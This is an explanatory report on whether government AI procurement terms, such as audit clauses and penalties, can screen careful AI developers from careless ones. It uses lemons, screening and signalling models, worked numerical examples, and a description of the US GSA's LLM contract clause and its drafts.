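# Can Procurement Terms Screen for AI Developers Who Behave Well Under Scrutiny?

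## What does it mean to screen a developer through a contract?

In economics, screening is a way for a buyer to learn something that sellers know about themselves but the buyer cannot see. The buyer sets terms, and the sellers' choices among those terms reveal the hidden information. Governments that buy artificial intelligence (AI) often lack this kind of information about developers. For example, two developers might bid to supply a benefits agency with a system that reads claims and flags the doubtful ones. Their products do about equally well in the demonstration, their prices are close, and both submit safety statements covering testing, human oversight, security, and incident response. One developer has spent heavily on the work its statement describes. It keeps records of what its tests found, pays people to try to break the system before release, and can trace a wrong decision back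 to its cause. The other has little more than a well-written statement. The agency's contracting officer (the official with authority to sign) cannot tell from the bids which developer is which.

Suppose the draft contract obliges the winner to open its test records to an outside auditor and to report every serious failure within three days. A developer that has the records loses little by agreeing, while one that lacks them must create them, forge them or withdraw. If it withdraws, the officer learns something that neither safety statement revealed, but if it signs, the officer learns nothing new, at least until the auditor arrives. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, list procurement, insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence as ways markets can press AI developers to take care, though they do not claim that markets alone would protect the public.

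### Hidden types and the price of not knowing

A seller's "hidden type" is economists' term for a fact about the seller that only the seller knows. Similarly, a tenant knows whether he pays his rent on time, but a new landlord does not. To keep the arithmetic short, this report assumes that the agency faces only two types of developer. A careful developer has invested in safety and can withstand inspection, while a careless one has not and cannot. Real firms lie somewhere along a range, and the same firm may be strict about security and lax about bias.

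*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how hidden quality harms a market for used cars through the price. Owners know whether their cars are bad ones, or "lemons", but buyers do not, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price and the owners of good cars keep them. In the paper's numerical example, quality is measured by what a car is worth to its owner and is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. At a price p, owners offer only the cars they value at p or less, so the average quality on offer is at most p/2. These cars are worth at most three-quarters of p to a buyer on average, so nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

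The same reasoning applies to the agency's purchase. Suppose a careful developer's system is worth $10 million to the agency, a careless developer's is worth $4 million, and half the developers are of each type. An agency that cannot tell them apart should pay no more than the average, $7 million. If careful work costs $8 million, the careful developer does not bid, and the agency gets the $4 million system even though it would have paid $9 million for the better one. This is adverse selection, in which hidden differences drive the better sellers out. Better sellers can also stay but be underpaid. With three careful developers for every careless one, the average rises to $8.5 million, and the careful developer bids but earns a smaller margin than its work deserves. Akerlof adds that the cost of dishonest dealing includes both the money buyers are cheated out of and the honest business it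 prevents.

Tests of whether real markets behave like this have had mixed results, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz. Gibbons and Katz found that workers who lost their jobs because a firm closed did better afterwards than similar workers whom an employer had chosen to fire, as we would expect if other employers treat being fired as a sign of a poor worker. Bond found no support for the theory in data on second-hand pickup trucks. The Academy says one reason is that buyers and sellers have already found ways round the problem.

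At least the starting condition seems to hold for AI. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which applies Akerlof's problem to AI systems in an experiment, begins with the observation that users often cannot tell whether a system is broadly reliable before they commit to it.

### Screening, signalling and what can go wrong with both

Michael Rothschild and Stiglitz asked what the uninformed side can do about it, using insurance as their example. An insurer cannot tell which drivers are accident-prone, so it offers two policies: full cover at a high premium, or a lower premium with a deductible, the part of any loss that customers pay themselves. Drivers who expect to crash choose full cover and the rest choose the deductible, so the insurer can infer their risk without relying on them to disclose it. In the Academy's account, the deductible is just large enough to deter the high-risk customers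 whom the low premium tempts.

Spence studied signalling, in which the informed party takes a costly step to reveal its hidden type, as when a job applicant completes a hard degree. To isolate this effect, he assumed that education adds nothing to a worker's productivity. Able workers still acquire it because it takes them less effort, and employers pay for it because less able workers don't find it worth the trouble. A developer is signalling if it commissions an outside audit before any buyer asks for one, whereas an agency is screening if it writes the audit into its contract terms. Either way, the step must cost the careless type sufficiently more than the careful type. This report calls that difference the cost gap.

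If the gap is wide enough, different types make different choices, as when cautious drivers take the deductible and reckless ones refuse it. This is called separation. Otherwise every type may make the same choice, which is called pooling. If every applicant for a flat ticks "non-smoker", for example, the landlord learns nothing from the answer. Spence showed that pooling can sustain itself. If employers assume that a degree is no sign of ability, they pay everyone the average wage, so nobody studies and the employers never see evidence that would change their minds.

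In Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance market, pooling high-risk and low-risk customers under one policy cannot last, because a rival insurer would lure away the low-risk customers with a policy that suits only them. A government buyer has little reason to expect the same result, which depends on competing insurers and a choice of policies. When an agency puts one standard clause in every contract, developers can only sign or stay away, and if the clause is acceptable to all of them, they will all sign.

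A careless developer can also accept a term and fake compliance. Economists call this imitation, and AI is making it easier. In the model of *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), AI assistance narrows the visible differences among applicants. Even when applicants no longer all send the same signal, some types may still share one, so the signal may not fully reveal an applicant's type. The paper is about people signaling their ability, but AI also makes a safety statement easy to write. Test records with dates, failures and names are harder to fake, especially if somebody checks them.

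### Choosing a careful developer and making one careful

So far we have treated care as a fixed trait. But developers also change their behaviour once they hold a contract, and the buyer may not see it. This is moral hazard, as when a driver stops locking the car once it is insured. The remedy looks different from screening. In a labour-market model by Carl Shapiro and Stiglitz, described by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, an employer checks its workers at random, fires those it catches shirking, and pays a wage high enough that workers don't want to lose the job. The workers put in effort, but the employer doesn't learn which of them are diligent by nature.

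A contract clause can likewise screen developers without improving their conduct, or the reverse. Suppose the agency asks bidders for the incident logs of their earlier products. The request comes too late to improve those products, so it can only separate the firms that kept honest logs from those that did not. Suppose instead that the agency withholds a large payment each time it discovers a failure the developer did not report. Both types of developer may sign and then report faithfully. The agency then gets better conduct from whichever developer it chose, but still does not know which type it has.

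Whether a contract selects careful developers or makes developers more careful matters most where the agency cannot observe their conduct. Penalties change conduct only as far as the agency can detect a breach, while a developer that is careful by habit or by investment will presumably take some of that care even where no auditor checks. The distinction also complicates the evidence, because a fall in failures after an agency adopts a new clause could mean that better developers won the contracts or that the same developers took more care. The Academy names this difficulty of telling adverse selection from moral hazard as an obstacle to testing the theory.

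### What a buyer can actually observe

A contracting officer can observe how a developer behaves when somebody looks, but cannot observe its care directly. "Behaving well under scrutiny" consists of four acts. The developer tells the truth about its tests, data and known faults. It lets the agency or an auditor examine the system and the records. It reports failures, including those the agency would not have found. And it corrects them and can show that it has. In the benefits case, a developer that discovers its system flagging claimants with foreign surnames too often would tell the agency, open the data to inspection, fix the fault and let someone else test the fix.

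These acts are an imperfect proxy for safety when nobody is looking. Moral hazard is the obvious reason, since a firm can keep one product in good order for the inspector and neglect the rest. An honest developer may also be incompetent, and report every failure promptly because it has so many. And a firm with sound engineering may refuse access to protect its trade secrets, so an officer who treats the refusal as a sign of guilt will turn away a good supplier.

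In *When Life Gives You AI*, some participants receive a signal about each AI system. A bad mark always means the system is a lemon, but a good mark can be wrong. Catching a developer in a lie to an auditor is close to that kind of bad mark, at least as evidence about the firm's honesty, while a clean audit resembles the good mark. Refusal to admit the auditor is weaker evidence than a detected lie, because careful firms sometimes refuse too.

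### Where a term can enter a public purchase

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government is rewriting, sets the order of steps in a US federal purchase. Nearly all federal agencies have adopted the new model text, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), but the formal rules were still proposals in September 2026.

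A competitive purchase by negotiation begins with a solicitation, usually a request for proposals. The solicitation describes what the agency needs, the contract terms it expects to use, and the factors it will use to judge bids, with their relative importance. The law professor David Rubenstein points out in The Regulatory Review's *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI* that agencies may evaluate proposals only on criteria stated in the solicitation. If an official thinks of audit access only after the bids are in, the agency can't score it without amending the solicitation.

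The agency then evaluates the proposals, and Part 15 of the *FAR Overhaul* describes several methods. In a tradeoff, the agency may pay more for a better proposal if the benefits merit the extra cost. Under "lowest price technically acceptable", the cheapest bid that meets the agency's minimum requirements wins, so exceeding them doesn't help a developer win. Civilian agencies must avoid that method as far as practicable when they buy mainly information technology services. Agencies normally also weigh past performance, and they must let bidders describe problems on earlier contracts and what they did to correct them.

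Before awarding a contract, the officer must also find the bidder "responsible". The Congressional Research Service's *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* distinguishes responsibility, which is an attribute of the contractor, from price, which is an attribute of the bid. Under Part 9 of the *FAR Overhaul*, a responsible contractor has, among other things, adequate resources and satisfactory records of performance and of integrity and business ethics. The standards do not mention AI, though one of them covers quality assurance and safety programmes where appropriate. Officers must presume that a firm with a recent serious failing is not responsible, unless the cause was outside its control or it has taken corrective action. That exception already gives some weight to correction, the last of the four acts. Officers cannot find a young firm non-responsible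 solely because it has no record.

After the officer signs, the developer does the work, and the agency later renews the contract, reopens it to competition or lets it lapse. Officials record their assessments of the work in a government database, which officers must consult before awarding any contract above a set value. Agencies can also debar a supplier, which excludes it from future government contracts for a period. They may do this only to protect the government's interest, never as punishment, so a developer's past concealment counts only to the extent that it makes the firm a risk now.

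The same audit clause has different effects at different points in this sequence. As a floor, it is a condition of eligibility, so a developer that refuses access cannot win the contract. Rubenstein suggests independent third-party auditing as a possible threshold for doing business with the government. A floor removes the developers that will not sign but does not distinguish among those that will. As a discriminator, the clause earns a better score for the bidder that offers more, such as access to the raw test logs rather than a summary. Part 15 requires evaluation factors to "support meaningful differentiation between competing proposals", and bidders who may choose how much to offer can reveal more about themselves than bidders who may only say yes. As a duty after award, the clause mainly affects the winner's conduct. It helps with selection only if careless developers anticipate it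 and either stay away or raise their price.

### Purchases with no contest

All of this assumes that vendors compete, but many purchases involve no competition. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for military buyers, describes full negotiation as an option when another method, an existing contract or a required source does not meet an agency's needs. A discriminator cannot distinguish between vendors in a sole-source purchase, because there is only one.

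City governments can acquire AI tools without the usual procurement checks. For *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) interviewed nineteen employees of seven US cities. Staff bought cheap AI tools on government purchasing cards, below the value at which bidding rules apply. Other tools came as donations, through university partnerships or free from the web, and vendors added AI features to software already under contract without telling anyone. In New Orleans, the usual checks did not apply because Palantir gave the police predictive software for free, and key officials and council members did not know about the arrangement. The researchers conclude that most guidance on responsible AI purchasing does not fit the majority of AI acquisitions. Interviews in seven cities cannot establish how common these routes are nationally, but AI could enter any government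 with similar rules in the same ways.

Governments buy much of their software from resellers, which hold the contract and pass on another firm's product. The officer then checks the reseller's finances and record, and the reseller accepts the audit clause, but the developer, which holds the test records, has signed nothing with the government. The agency therefore screens only the reseller unless the contract includes a flow-down that reaches the developer. A flow-down, the usual remedy, requires the main contractor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors. Part 9 of the *FAR Overhaul* takes a similar approach to responsibility. The main contractor generally vets its own subcontractors, although the officer may examine one directly when that is in the government's interest.

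## When does a clause separate careful developers from careless ones?

An audit clause separates developers if careful ones gain by signing it and careless ones do not. That depends on what the contract is worth, what honest compliance costs each type, what faking compliance costs, and what a developer loses if an auditor catches it faking. The model below combines these in a few lines of algebra, using illustrative figures in an arbitrary unit, such as $100,000.

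### Comply, fake or stay out

Let V be the money a developer has left from the contract after paying for the ordinary work but before spending anything on the clause, and suppose V is 100. A careful developer already keeps test records and incident logs, so honest compliance costs it only 20 (c), mostly in staff time. It signs and keeps 80. A careless developer must first build the testing and record-keeping it lacks, so honest compliance costs it 120 (u). It would lose 20 by complying honestly, so it would rather stay out and earn nothing.

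But it can also cheat. For a cost of 5 (k), it can write up tests it never ran. An auditor sees through the fake with probability p. The agency then cancels the contract, so the developer loses the whole of V, and also collects a penalty F. On average the faker earns

(1 − p)V − pF − k

because it keeps V when the audit misses the fake, pays F when the audit finds it, and spends k either way. Imitation fails when this sum is below zero, which happens when

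p > (V − k) / (V + F).

If the developer loses only the contract, so that F is zero, the audit must catch more than 95% of fakes. This threshold falls to 47.5% with a penalty of 100 and to 19% with a penalty of 400. Cancellation alone is a weak threat because the faker loses only money it could not have earned honestly.

The timing of the audit matters too. Suppose the audit exposes a fake halfway through the contract and the developer keeps half of V. With a penalty of 100, the audit must now catch more than 63% of fakes to deter faking. With no penalty, even certain detection would not deter the faker, who spends 5 and keeps 50.

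A buyer can thus make up for weak detection with heavy penalties. Polinsky and Shavell's (2008) survey of the economics of enforcement, *law, public enforcement of*, traces the idea to Gary Becker. Because inspectors cost money and fines do not, an authority can raise the fine, inspect less often and still deter the same offenders. An agency with few auditors will find this attractive, although wrongful findings, discussed below, limit how far it can raise penalties.

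The cheaper it is to fake test records, the more often the buyer has to catch fakers to deter them. If convincing records cost 40 to forge, a penalty of 100 would deter fakers at a detection rate of 30% instead of 47.5%. AI tools that write plausible records lower k, and they may also raise c. In the model of *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, easier imitation forces abler applicants to produce more to stand out, and this extra work can outweigh the effort AI saves them, even when employers still learn who is able. A careful developer might similarly have to open more of its records than before to prove the same thing.

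A careless developer will choose the cheaper of upgrading, at 120, and faking, whose full expected cost is k + p(V + F), so the cost gap that matters is between 20 and the cheaper option. With a detection rate of 50% and a penalty of 100, faking costs 105 on average, slightly more than the contract is worth.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that delegate work to one another and cannot check each other's advertised skills. A credential separates reliable agents from unreliable ones only if it costs the reliable ones no more than they gain from holding it and costs the unreliable ones more than they gain from faking it. Mittal also simulated a market in which unreliable agents were right 55% of the time and reliable ones 92%. When agents could advertise without any check, reliability fell to 55% within a few rounds, because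 nobody had a reason to pay for being reliable. When faking cost 1.5 times what it gained, reliability stayed near 92%. Mittal chose all these figures, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but is not evidence about real markets.

### How a larger contract can undo separation

With the detection rate held at 50% and the penalty at 100, a careless developer earns 0.5V − 55 by faking and V − 120 by upgrading, where V is the value of the contract. The table gives the profit from each choice at three contract values.

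| Contract value | Careful developer complies | Careless developer fakes | Careless developer upgrades | Careless developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | −5 | −20 | Stay out |
| 120 | 100 | 5 | 0 | Fake |
| 140 | 120 | 15 | 20 | Upgrade |

When the contract is worth less than 110, careless developers stay out, so the clause separates them from careful ones. Between 110 and 130, they sign and fake compliance. Signing then no longer distinguishes the two types (pooling), though the audit will later expose half of the fakers. Above 130, careless developers upgrade instead, because an extra unit of contract value is worth a full unit to an honest supplier but only half a unit to a faker, who has an even chance of losing it. Upgrading therefore eventually becomes more profitable than faking. At that point every developer meets the clause's standard, so it no longer screens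 any of them out.

A bigger contract can therefore stop the clause from separating careful developers from careless ones and still improve conduct. When the contract is worth 140, the agency cannot tell which bidder was careful to begin with, but whichever one wins will have real test records. An agency that cares only about this one system may well prefer this. It has more reason for concern if it also relies on the developer to be careful where no auditor checks.

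*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that chooses how open to make its system to audit and, separately, how much harm to prevent. The buyer accepts only systems that meet a minimum of openness, and the vendor meets that minimum exactly, because more openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely. How much harm the vendor prevents depends on the penalties it expects and on whether anyone can detect the harm independently. The model shows why a developer that upgrades to win a contract may do no more than the clause demands, but it cannot show a clause selecting better vendors, because all its vendors are alike.

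Careless developers fake on only a narrow range of contracts in this example because the audit is nearly good enough to deter faking altogether. If it caught 53% of fakes, or if the penalty were 110, faking would never be their best choice. They would stay out of contracts worth less than 120 and upgrade for larger ones. If the audit caught only 20% of fakes and the penalty stayed at 100, they would fake on any contract worth between about 31 and 475. A small pilot might then separate careful developers from careless ones, while the national rollout that followed attracted every developer willing to fake.

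Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, finds a similar dependence on stakes in professional services. The paper models firms, such as radiology practices, that use AI and whose clients cannot tell whether anyone on staff could still catch its mistakes. A firm can pledge to pay damages whenever a mistake gets through, and the pledge costs less for a firm with practised staff. A given pledge separates competent firms from incompetent ones only within a range of contract values. Below that range, competent firms find the pledge too expensive, and above it, incompetent firms make the pledge too. A buyer with contracts of very different sizes should therefore not expect one standard clause to screen equally well in all of them.

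A careless developer upgrades rather than fakes, provided the contract covers the cost, when the saving from faking, u − k, is less than the expected loss, p(V + F). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar rule to firms that handle personal data, using illustrative figures in rupees. Compliance costs 100 million a year, while a violator risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. If the chance of a breach that the authorities detect and punish is 15%, violators lose 525 million on average, so firms comply. Even a 3% chance would be enough. The book concludes that with fines this large, the limit on compliance is the regulator's capacity to detect breaches.

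The threshold is low because compliance is assumed to be very cheap, which makes the possible loss 35 times the saving. In the procurement example, a developer that fakes compliance on a contract worth 130 saves 115 and risks 230, only twice as much, so the audit must succeed at least half the time. Real procurement may well be closer to this second case if careless developers would have to rebuild their testing from scratch.

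### Why penalties have a ceiling

So far the auditor has never accused an honest developer. Suppose that it wrongly finds a careful one in breach with probability e, set at 0.1. The careful developer then loses V and pays F one time in ten, so signing earns it

(1 − e)V − eF − c.

With V at 100, careful developers' profit is 70 minus a tenth of the penalty F, so they stop bidding if F is above 700. A penalty of 400 already cuts their profit to 30, from the 80 they would earn under a faultless audit. If the auditor were wrong twice as often, they would stop bidding at penalties above 300.

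The ceiling also means that some audits are too inaccurate for any penalty to work. Even at 700, the audit must catch about 12% of fakes to deter them, which is only slightly higher than its rate of wrongful findings against honest firms. In general, the detection rate divided by the rate of wrongful findings must exceed (V − k)/(V − c), or about 1.19 here. An auditor who finds fault more often with careful and careless developers alike does not raise this ratio.

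Wrongful findings also change the behaviour of careless developers, because a firm that upgrades would still face them. With a penalty of 100 and a detection rate of 50%, upgrading now beats faking only when the contract is worth more than 187.5, up from 130. In their survey, Polinsky and Shavell describe the same two effects in law enforcement generally. Mistaken convictions weaken deterrence by narrowing the difference between what offenders and innocent people can expect to pay, and they discourage people from taking part in useful activities. They add that when people dislike risk, the best fine may be well below the maximum, even without mistakes. A small developer that one penalty could ruin has good reason to dislike risk.

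In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) name the two properties a buyer or regulator wants in a rule. A rule achieves "obedience" if providers that don't meet it expect to lose by entering the market, and "feasibility" if providers that do meet it expect to profit. Heavier penalties make obedience easier to achieve, but they make feasibility harder to achieve when auditors make mistakes.

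Careful developers may leave even when auditors never err. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Without a rule, the supplier may spend too little on safety because the firms it supplies capture part of the benefit. A minimum safety rule increases that spending, but a strict one cuts profits and can push the supplier out of the market. A developer could similarly drop out when an agency buys through a reseller and extends the audit clause to the developer with a flow-down. If the reseller keeps most of the contract's value and leaves the developer with 15, a careful developer will refuse a clause that costs it 20.

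### What a signature tells the buyer

Careless developers differ in how well they can fake being careful and how much they fear a penalty, so some may sign while others stay out. Suppose 40% of the developers that might bid are careful, and all of these sign. The agency can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a signer is careful, which is the number of careful signers divided by the total number of signers.

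Suppose 40 of 100 developers are careful, and all 40 sign. If the 60 careless ones also sign, the agency's estimate of the chance that a signer is careful stays at 40%. If half of the careless ones sign, 40 of the 70 signers are careful, and the estimate rises to 57%. If only a tenth of them sign, 40 of the 46 signers are careful, and the estimate rises to 87%.

Whether it is enough for 57% of signers to be careful depends on the purchase. A careful system was worth $10 million to the benefits agency and a careless one $4 million, while careful work cost $8 million. At 57%, the average system is worth $7.4 million, so a price that reflects the average still drives careful developers away. At 87%, the average is $9.2 million and they can afford to bid. The clause has to raise the share of signers who are careful above two-thirds, which requires that no more than a third of careless developers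 sign.

When every developer signs, the agency has to wait for the audit to tell them apart. If the audit catches half of the careless developers and never wrongly finds a careful one in breach, a clean result raises the estimated chance that a developer is careful from 40% to 57%, and a breach finding proves that the developer is careless. If the audit also wrongly finds one careful developer in ten in breach, a clean result raises the estimate only to 55%, and a breach finding leaves a 12% chance that the developer is careful. That remaining doubt about a breach finding may matter more to a buyer than the small drop from 57% to 55%. *When Life Gives You AI* makes the related point that even a simple badge on AI systems can reduce the adoption of harmful ones if low marks reliably identify them.

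Buyers' beliefs can also prevent a clause from working, even when the costs would allow it. In both Mittal's and Bauer's models, developers may all decline a credential that could separate them, because buyers would treat an unexpected credential as uninformative or even as a bad sign. Mittal considers this outcome implausible, since only a reliable agent would profit from taking the credential anyway, and buyers should realise this. Bauer does not rule it out. The problem mainly affects optional terms, such as extra audit access that a bidder may offer for a better score. An agency that wants such offers would do well to state in the solicitation how it will score them. A compulsory clause is less vulnerable because a developer that declines it loses the contract.

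### Where real suppliers differ from the model

When the cost of honest compliance varies continuously across developers, instead of taking just two values, a single clause creates a cutoff. With V at 100, a detection rate of 50% and a penalty of 100, nobody gains by faking, and every developer that can comply for less than 100 signs. The agency learns that the winner's compliance cost was below 100, but not whether it was 20 or 95. Mittal notes that a credential that comes in degrees can reveal more, with more reliable agents choosing more demanding versions.

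Firms that are careful in some ways and careless in others are harder to screen. Singh and colleagues show that requirements a regulator could enforce individually typically stop working when the regulator combines them in a checklist. Suppose a clause demands at least 80% accuracy for each of two groups of claimants. One of the developer's models scores 95% for the first group and 75% for the second, and another does the reverse, so neither passes. But if the developer sends each claim to one of the two models at random, it averages 85% for both groups and passes without improving either model. The buyer can tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but the tighter rule also shuts out some developers that meet the requirements properly.

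Singh and colleagues suggest using a single weighted score instead, and they show that some rules without this weakness work in practice. In one experiment, two image classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds, and one of them relied heavily on the photograph's background. The researchers set an entry fee of 15 and offered licences whose value grew with good test results, up to 250. The sounder model's licence reached the maximum, while the other's never earned back the fee. An agency would like to see this kind of separation, though it was easier to achieve here because the task was narrow and had known answers.

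Some careful developers are secretive for good reasons. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want governments to require audits when they buy AI, but they accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details of safety and security are legitimately confidential. A developer that fears leaks of its model or its defences may add a disclosure cost of 90 to the usual 20, and will turn down a contract worth 100. If half of the 40 careful developers refuse for this reason and half of the 60 careless ones sign, the signers are 20 careful and 30 careless. The agency's estimate that a signer is careful is then back at 40%, so it has learned nothing from the clause. If three-quarters of the careful ones refuse, the estimate falls to 25%, and a signature becomes evidence that a developer is careless.

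The buyer can reduce this problem by limiting who sees the information. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already give financial auditors access to their accounts and hired hackers access to their systems under strict terms, and suggest that a few auditors could examine the most sensitive material on site under a nondisclosure agreement. Such a clause makes it easier for a careful but secretive firm to comply, without helping a firm that has no records to show.

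Size is a more troublesome confounder because it can make a clause select large developers instead of careful ones. A large vendor may have a compliance department that produces logs, answers auditors and files the required reports, however carefully or carelessly its engineers work. Suppose the department costs 120 and serves ten contracts. The cost per contract is then 12, less than the 20 that a careful developer pays in the basic model. A small careful firm that needs much the same department for a single contract would pay more than the contract is worth. The large vendor would therefore sign and the small firm would not, which could lead the agency to conclude wrongly that the large vendor is more careful.

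*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses this mixture in general terms. The people in its model differ in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve their appearance. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their ability to game the test and less about how they would naturally behave. So a bigger contract can make a developer's conduct weaker evidence of its natural behaviour, even if nobody forges anything.

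Size may also help. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) models a safety violation as more damaging to the reputation of an established AI company than to that of a new entrant. If being exposed as a faker would cost a large vendor another 100 in lost business elsewhere, a contract penalty of 100 would deter it at a detection rate of 32% instead of 47.5%. A large firm's signature may then be better evidence that its records are genuine, but still poor evidence that it takes more care than the paperwork requires. An agency could reduce the distortion by comparing bidders of similar size or by paying small firms' audit costs.

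Penalties also work only if the supplier can pay them. A developer with assets of 40 can pay at most 40, whatever penalty the contract sets, so the audit must catch 68% of its fakes to deter it. If the agency sets a penalty of 400 and catches only 20% of fakes, it will deter a firm that can pay, but this developer can still expect to make 67 by faking. Bauer notes that courts may also refuse to enforce a penalty that exceeds some multiple of the loss, which can lower the limit further.

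In Bauer's model, insurance helps with this only if the insurer inspects the firm. An insurer that charges every firm the same premium removes the cost of failure for careful and careless firms alike. In Bauer's example, the firm has capital of 1.2 and the insurer can cover 1.8. The range of contract values over which one pledge can separate careful firms from careless ones is proportional to 1.2 if the insurer never audits and to 3.45 if it audits fully. Polinsky and Shavell mention another partial remedy, punishing the dangerous act instead of the harm it causes. Because the act doesn't always cause harm, the fine can be smaller, and more firms can afford it. A penalty for missing test records is one example.

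The detection rate may also change when an agency audits more, so doubling the audits may not catch twice as many fakers. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) finds that when a buyer tests a supplier over time, more intensive monitoring can lead a bad supplier to imitate a good one. In the market studied by *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, a higher compulsory minimum of verification can leave the buyer knowing less, because the company that sells AI assistance responds by offering it to the less able applicants instead of the abler ones.

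Finally, the buyer has to act on what it finds. With V and F both at 100 and an audit that catches half of all fakes, the agency must cancel and collect in at least 95% of the cases it detects. If it does so in only half of them, faking earns 45. With a penalty of 400, the agency could let off up to 62% of those it catches. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which makes the case for independent certification, concedes that price, convenience, speed or brand still drive many purchasing decisions, and that a certificate has little commercial effect unless buyers use it. Buyers may also stop testing too soon. In *Dynamic Test Design*, a buyer that is nearly sure about a supplier would rather decide than keep testing, unless it has committed in advance, which is an argument for fixing the audit schedule in the contract.

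A buyer that cannot easily change suppliers has even less reason to monitor its vendor. In an example from Burnat and Davidson, a system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing to prevent it. When switching is very costly and nobody audits independently, the buyer hardly monitors the vendor, and the chance is 37%. Cheaper switching lowers it to 27%, because evidence of harm is more useful to a buyer that can leave. It reaches zero only when strong independent audits are added, even though the procurement minimum is the same in all three cases.

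## What do government AI contracts ask for now?

Since 19 October 2026, contracting officers at the US General Services Administration (GSA) have had to include a standard AI clause, 552.239-7001, in new contracts for products built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. GSA also negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through, so its terms can affect their purchases too. The law firm Alston & Bird reported that GSA intended an earlier draft of the clause for its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated offers.

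The clause is a "class deviation", a standing exception to GSA's regulations. It works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Existing contracts do not change automatically, but *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets officers add such changes to them "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the supplier something in return.

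According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers chatbots, agents and other tools in which an LLM is a material feature, if government data goes in or comes out. A contractor that uses AI only inside its own business is exempt. The clause would therefore cover the benefits agency's claim reader if it ran on an LLM, but not if it were an older statistical scoring model, even though either could wrongly flag a claimant. GSA wrote the clause mainly to safeguard government data, and the terms that might help a buyer screen developers are secondary.

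### What a supplier agrees to

A supplier must give the government documentation on request, including its methods of testing for bias, as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’*. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), listed system cards (a developer's own summary of a model's abilities and test results), known biases and limitations, and performance figures. It asked only for "existing commercial documentation", so a developer whose existing papers were enough to show compliance would not have had to write anything new.

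For agents, which carry out several steps on their own, the supplier must also provide a summary of the recorded steps and the sources the system consulted. If the claim reader searched a claimant's file before flagging the claim, the agency should be able to see which documents the system retrieved. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), which recommends parts of the clause to private buyers, points out two limits. The duty applies only as far as the system performs and records these functions, and a supplier whose product lacks a required function when the contract is awarded may promise its best efforts to develop it and offer a stopgap.

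The agency's strongest right is to test the product itself. It may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Zava notes that these tests apply to the system as the agency's staff use it, so a supplier can't satisfy the clause with a demonstration copy. The March draft also classed the test questions and methods as government data, which the agency didn't have to disclose. As Will and Zava describe it, the final right doesn't require an agency to show its tests in advance. The supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools for running the tests, whereas the March draft required it to provide them outright.

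The clause sets two reporting deadlines. A supplier has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens the system's safeguards, increases its bias or makes its answers less truthful. The report must describe the change, the reason for it, how the supplier evaluated it and any harm it found. The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so the agency may hear of it only after its staff have started using the altered system. The supplier has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause itself. In the March draft, the 72-hour deadline applied to confirmed or suspected security incidents, and the supplier had to send daily updates until it resolved them.

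When suppliers retire a model, they must also use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the replacement alongside the old model for at least 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor versions). If another company controls the retirement, the supplier must pass on that company's notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide access to the replacement as soon as it becomes available.

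A main contractor must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the LLM and handle government data. It must also use "best efforts" to vet them, and must be able to show their attestations and a record of its checks. This would close part of the gap that resellers create, since a developer that hosts its own model for the agency would have to accept the terms. But a developer that only publishes a model, which the contractor then runs on its own servers, never handles the agency's data and so seems to fall outside the clause. That developer would have made no commitments to the government, even though it decided whether to test the model for safety.

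The government can suspend use of the LLM at any time if problems arise. If it ends a contract for cause, the supplier owes the costs of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

### From the March draft to the final text

According to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), GSA released the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026, then postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April after industry reacted. The draft applied to contracts for any kind of AI and banned foreign AI systems and components outright. It also made contractors responsible for every company that supplied or operated the AI, including companies outside the contract.

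In June, GSA asked for comments on a second draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). This draft covered only LLMs that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists new protections for suppliers: they could withhold trade secrets from the documentation, their liability for decommissioning was capped, and the government had to give them written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. The duties still reached far down the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that they would bind developers, operators, integrators and service providers who might not be party to the main contract.

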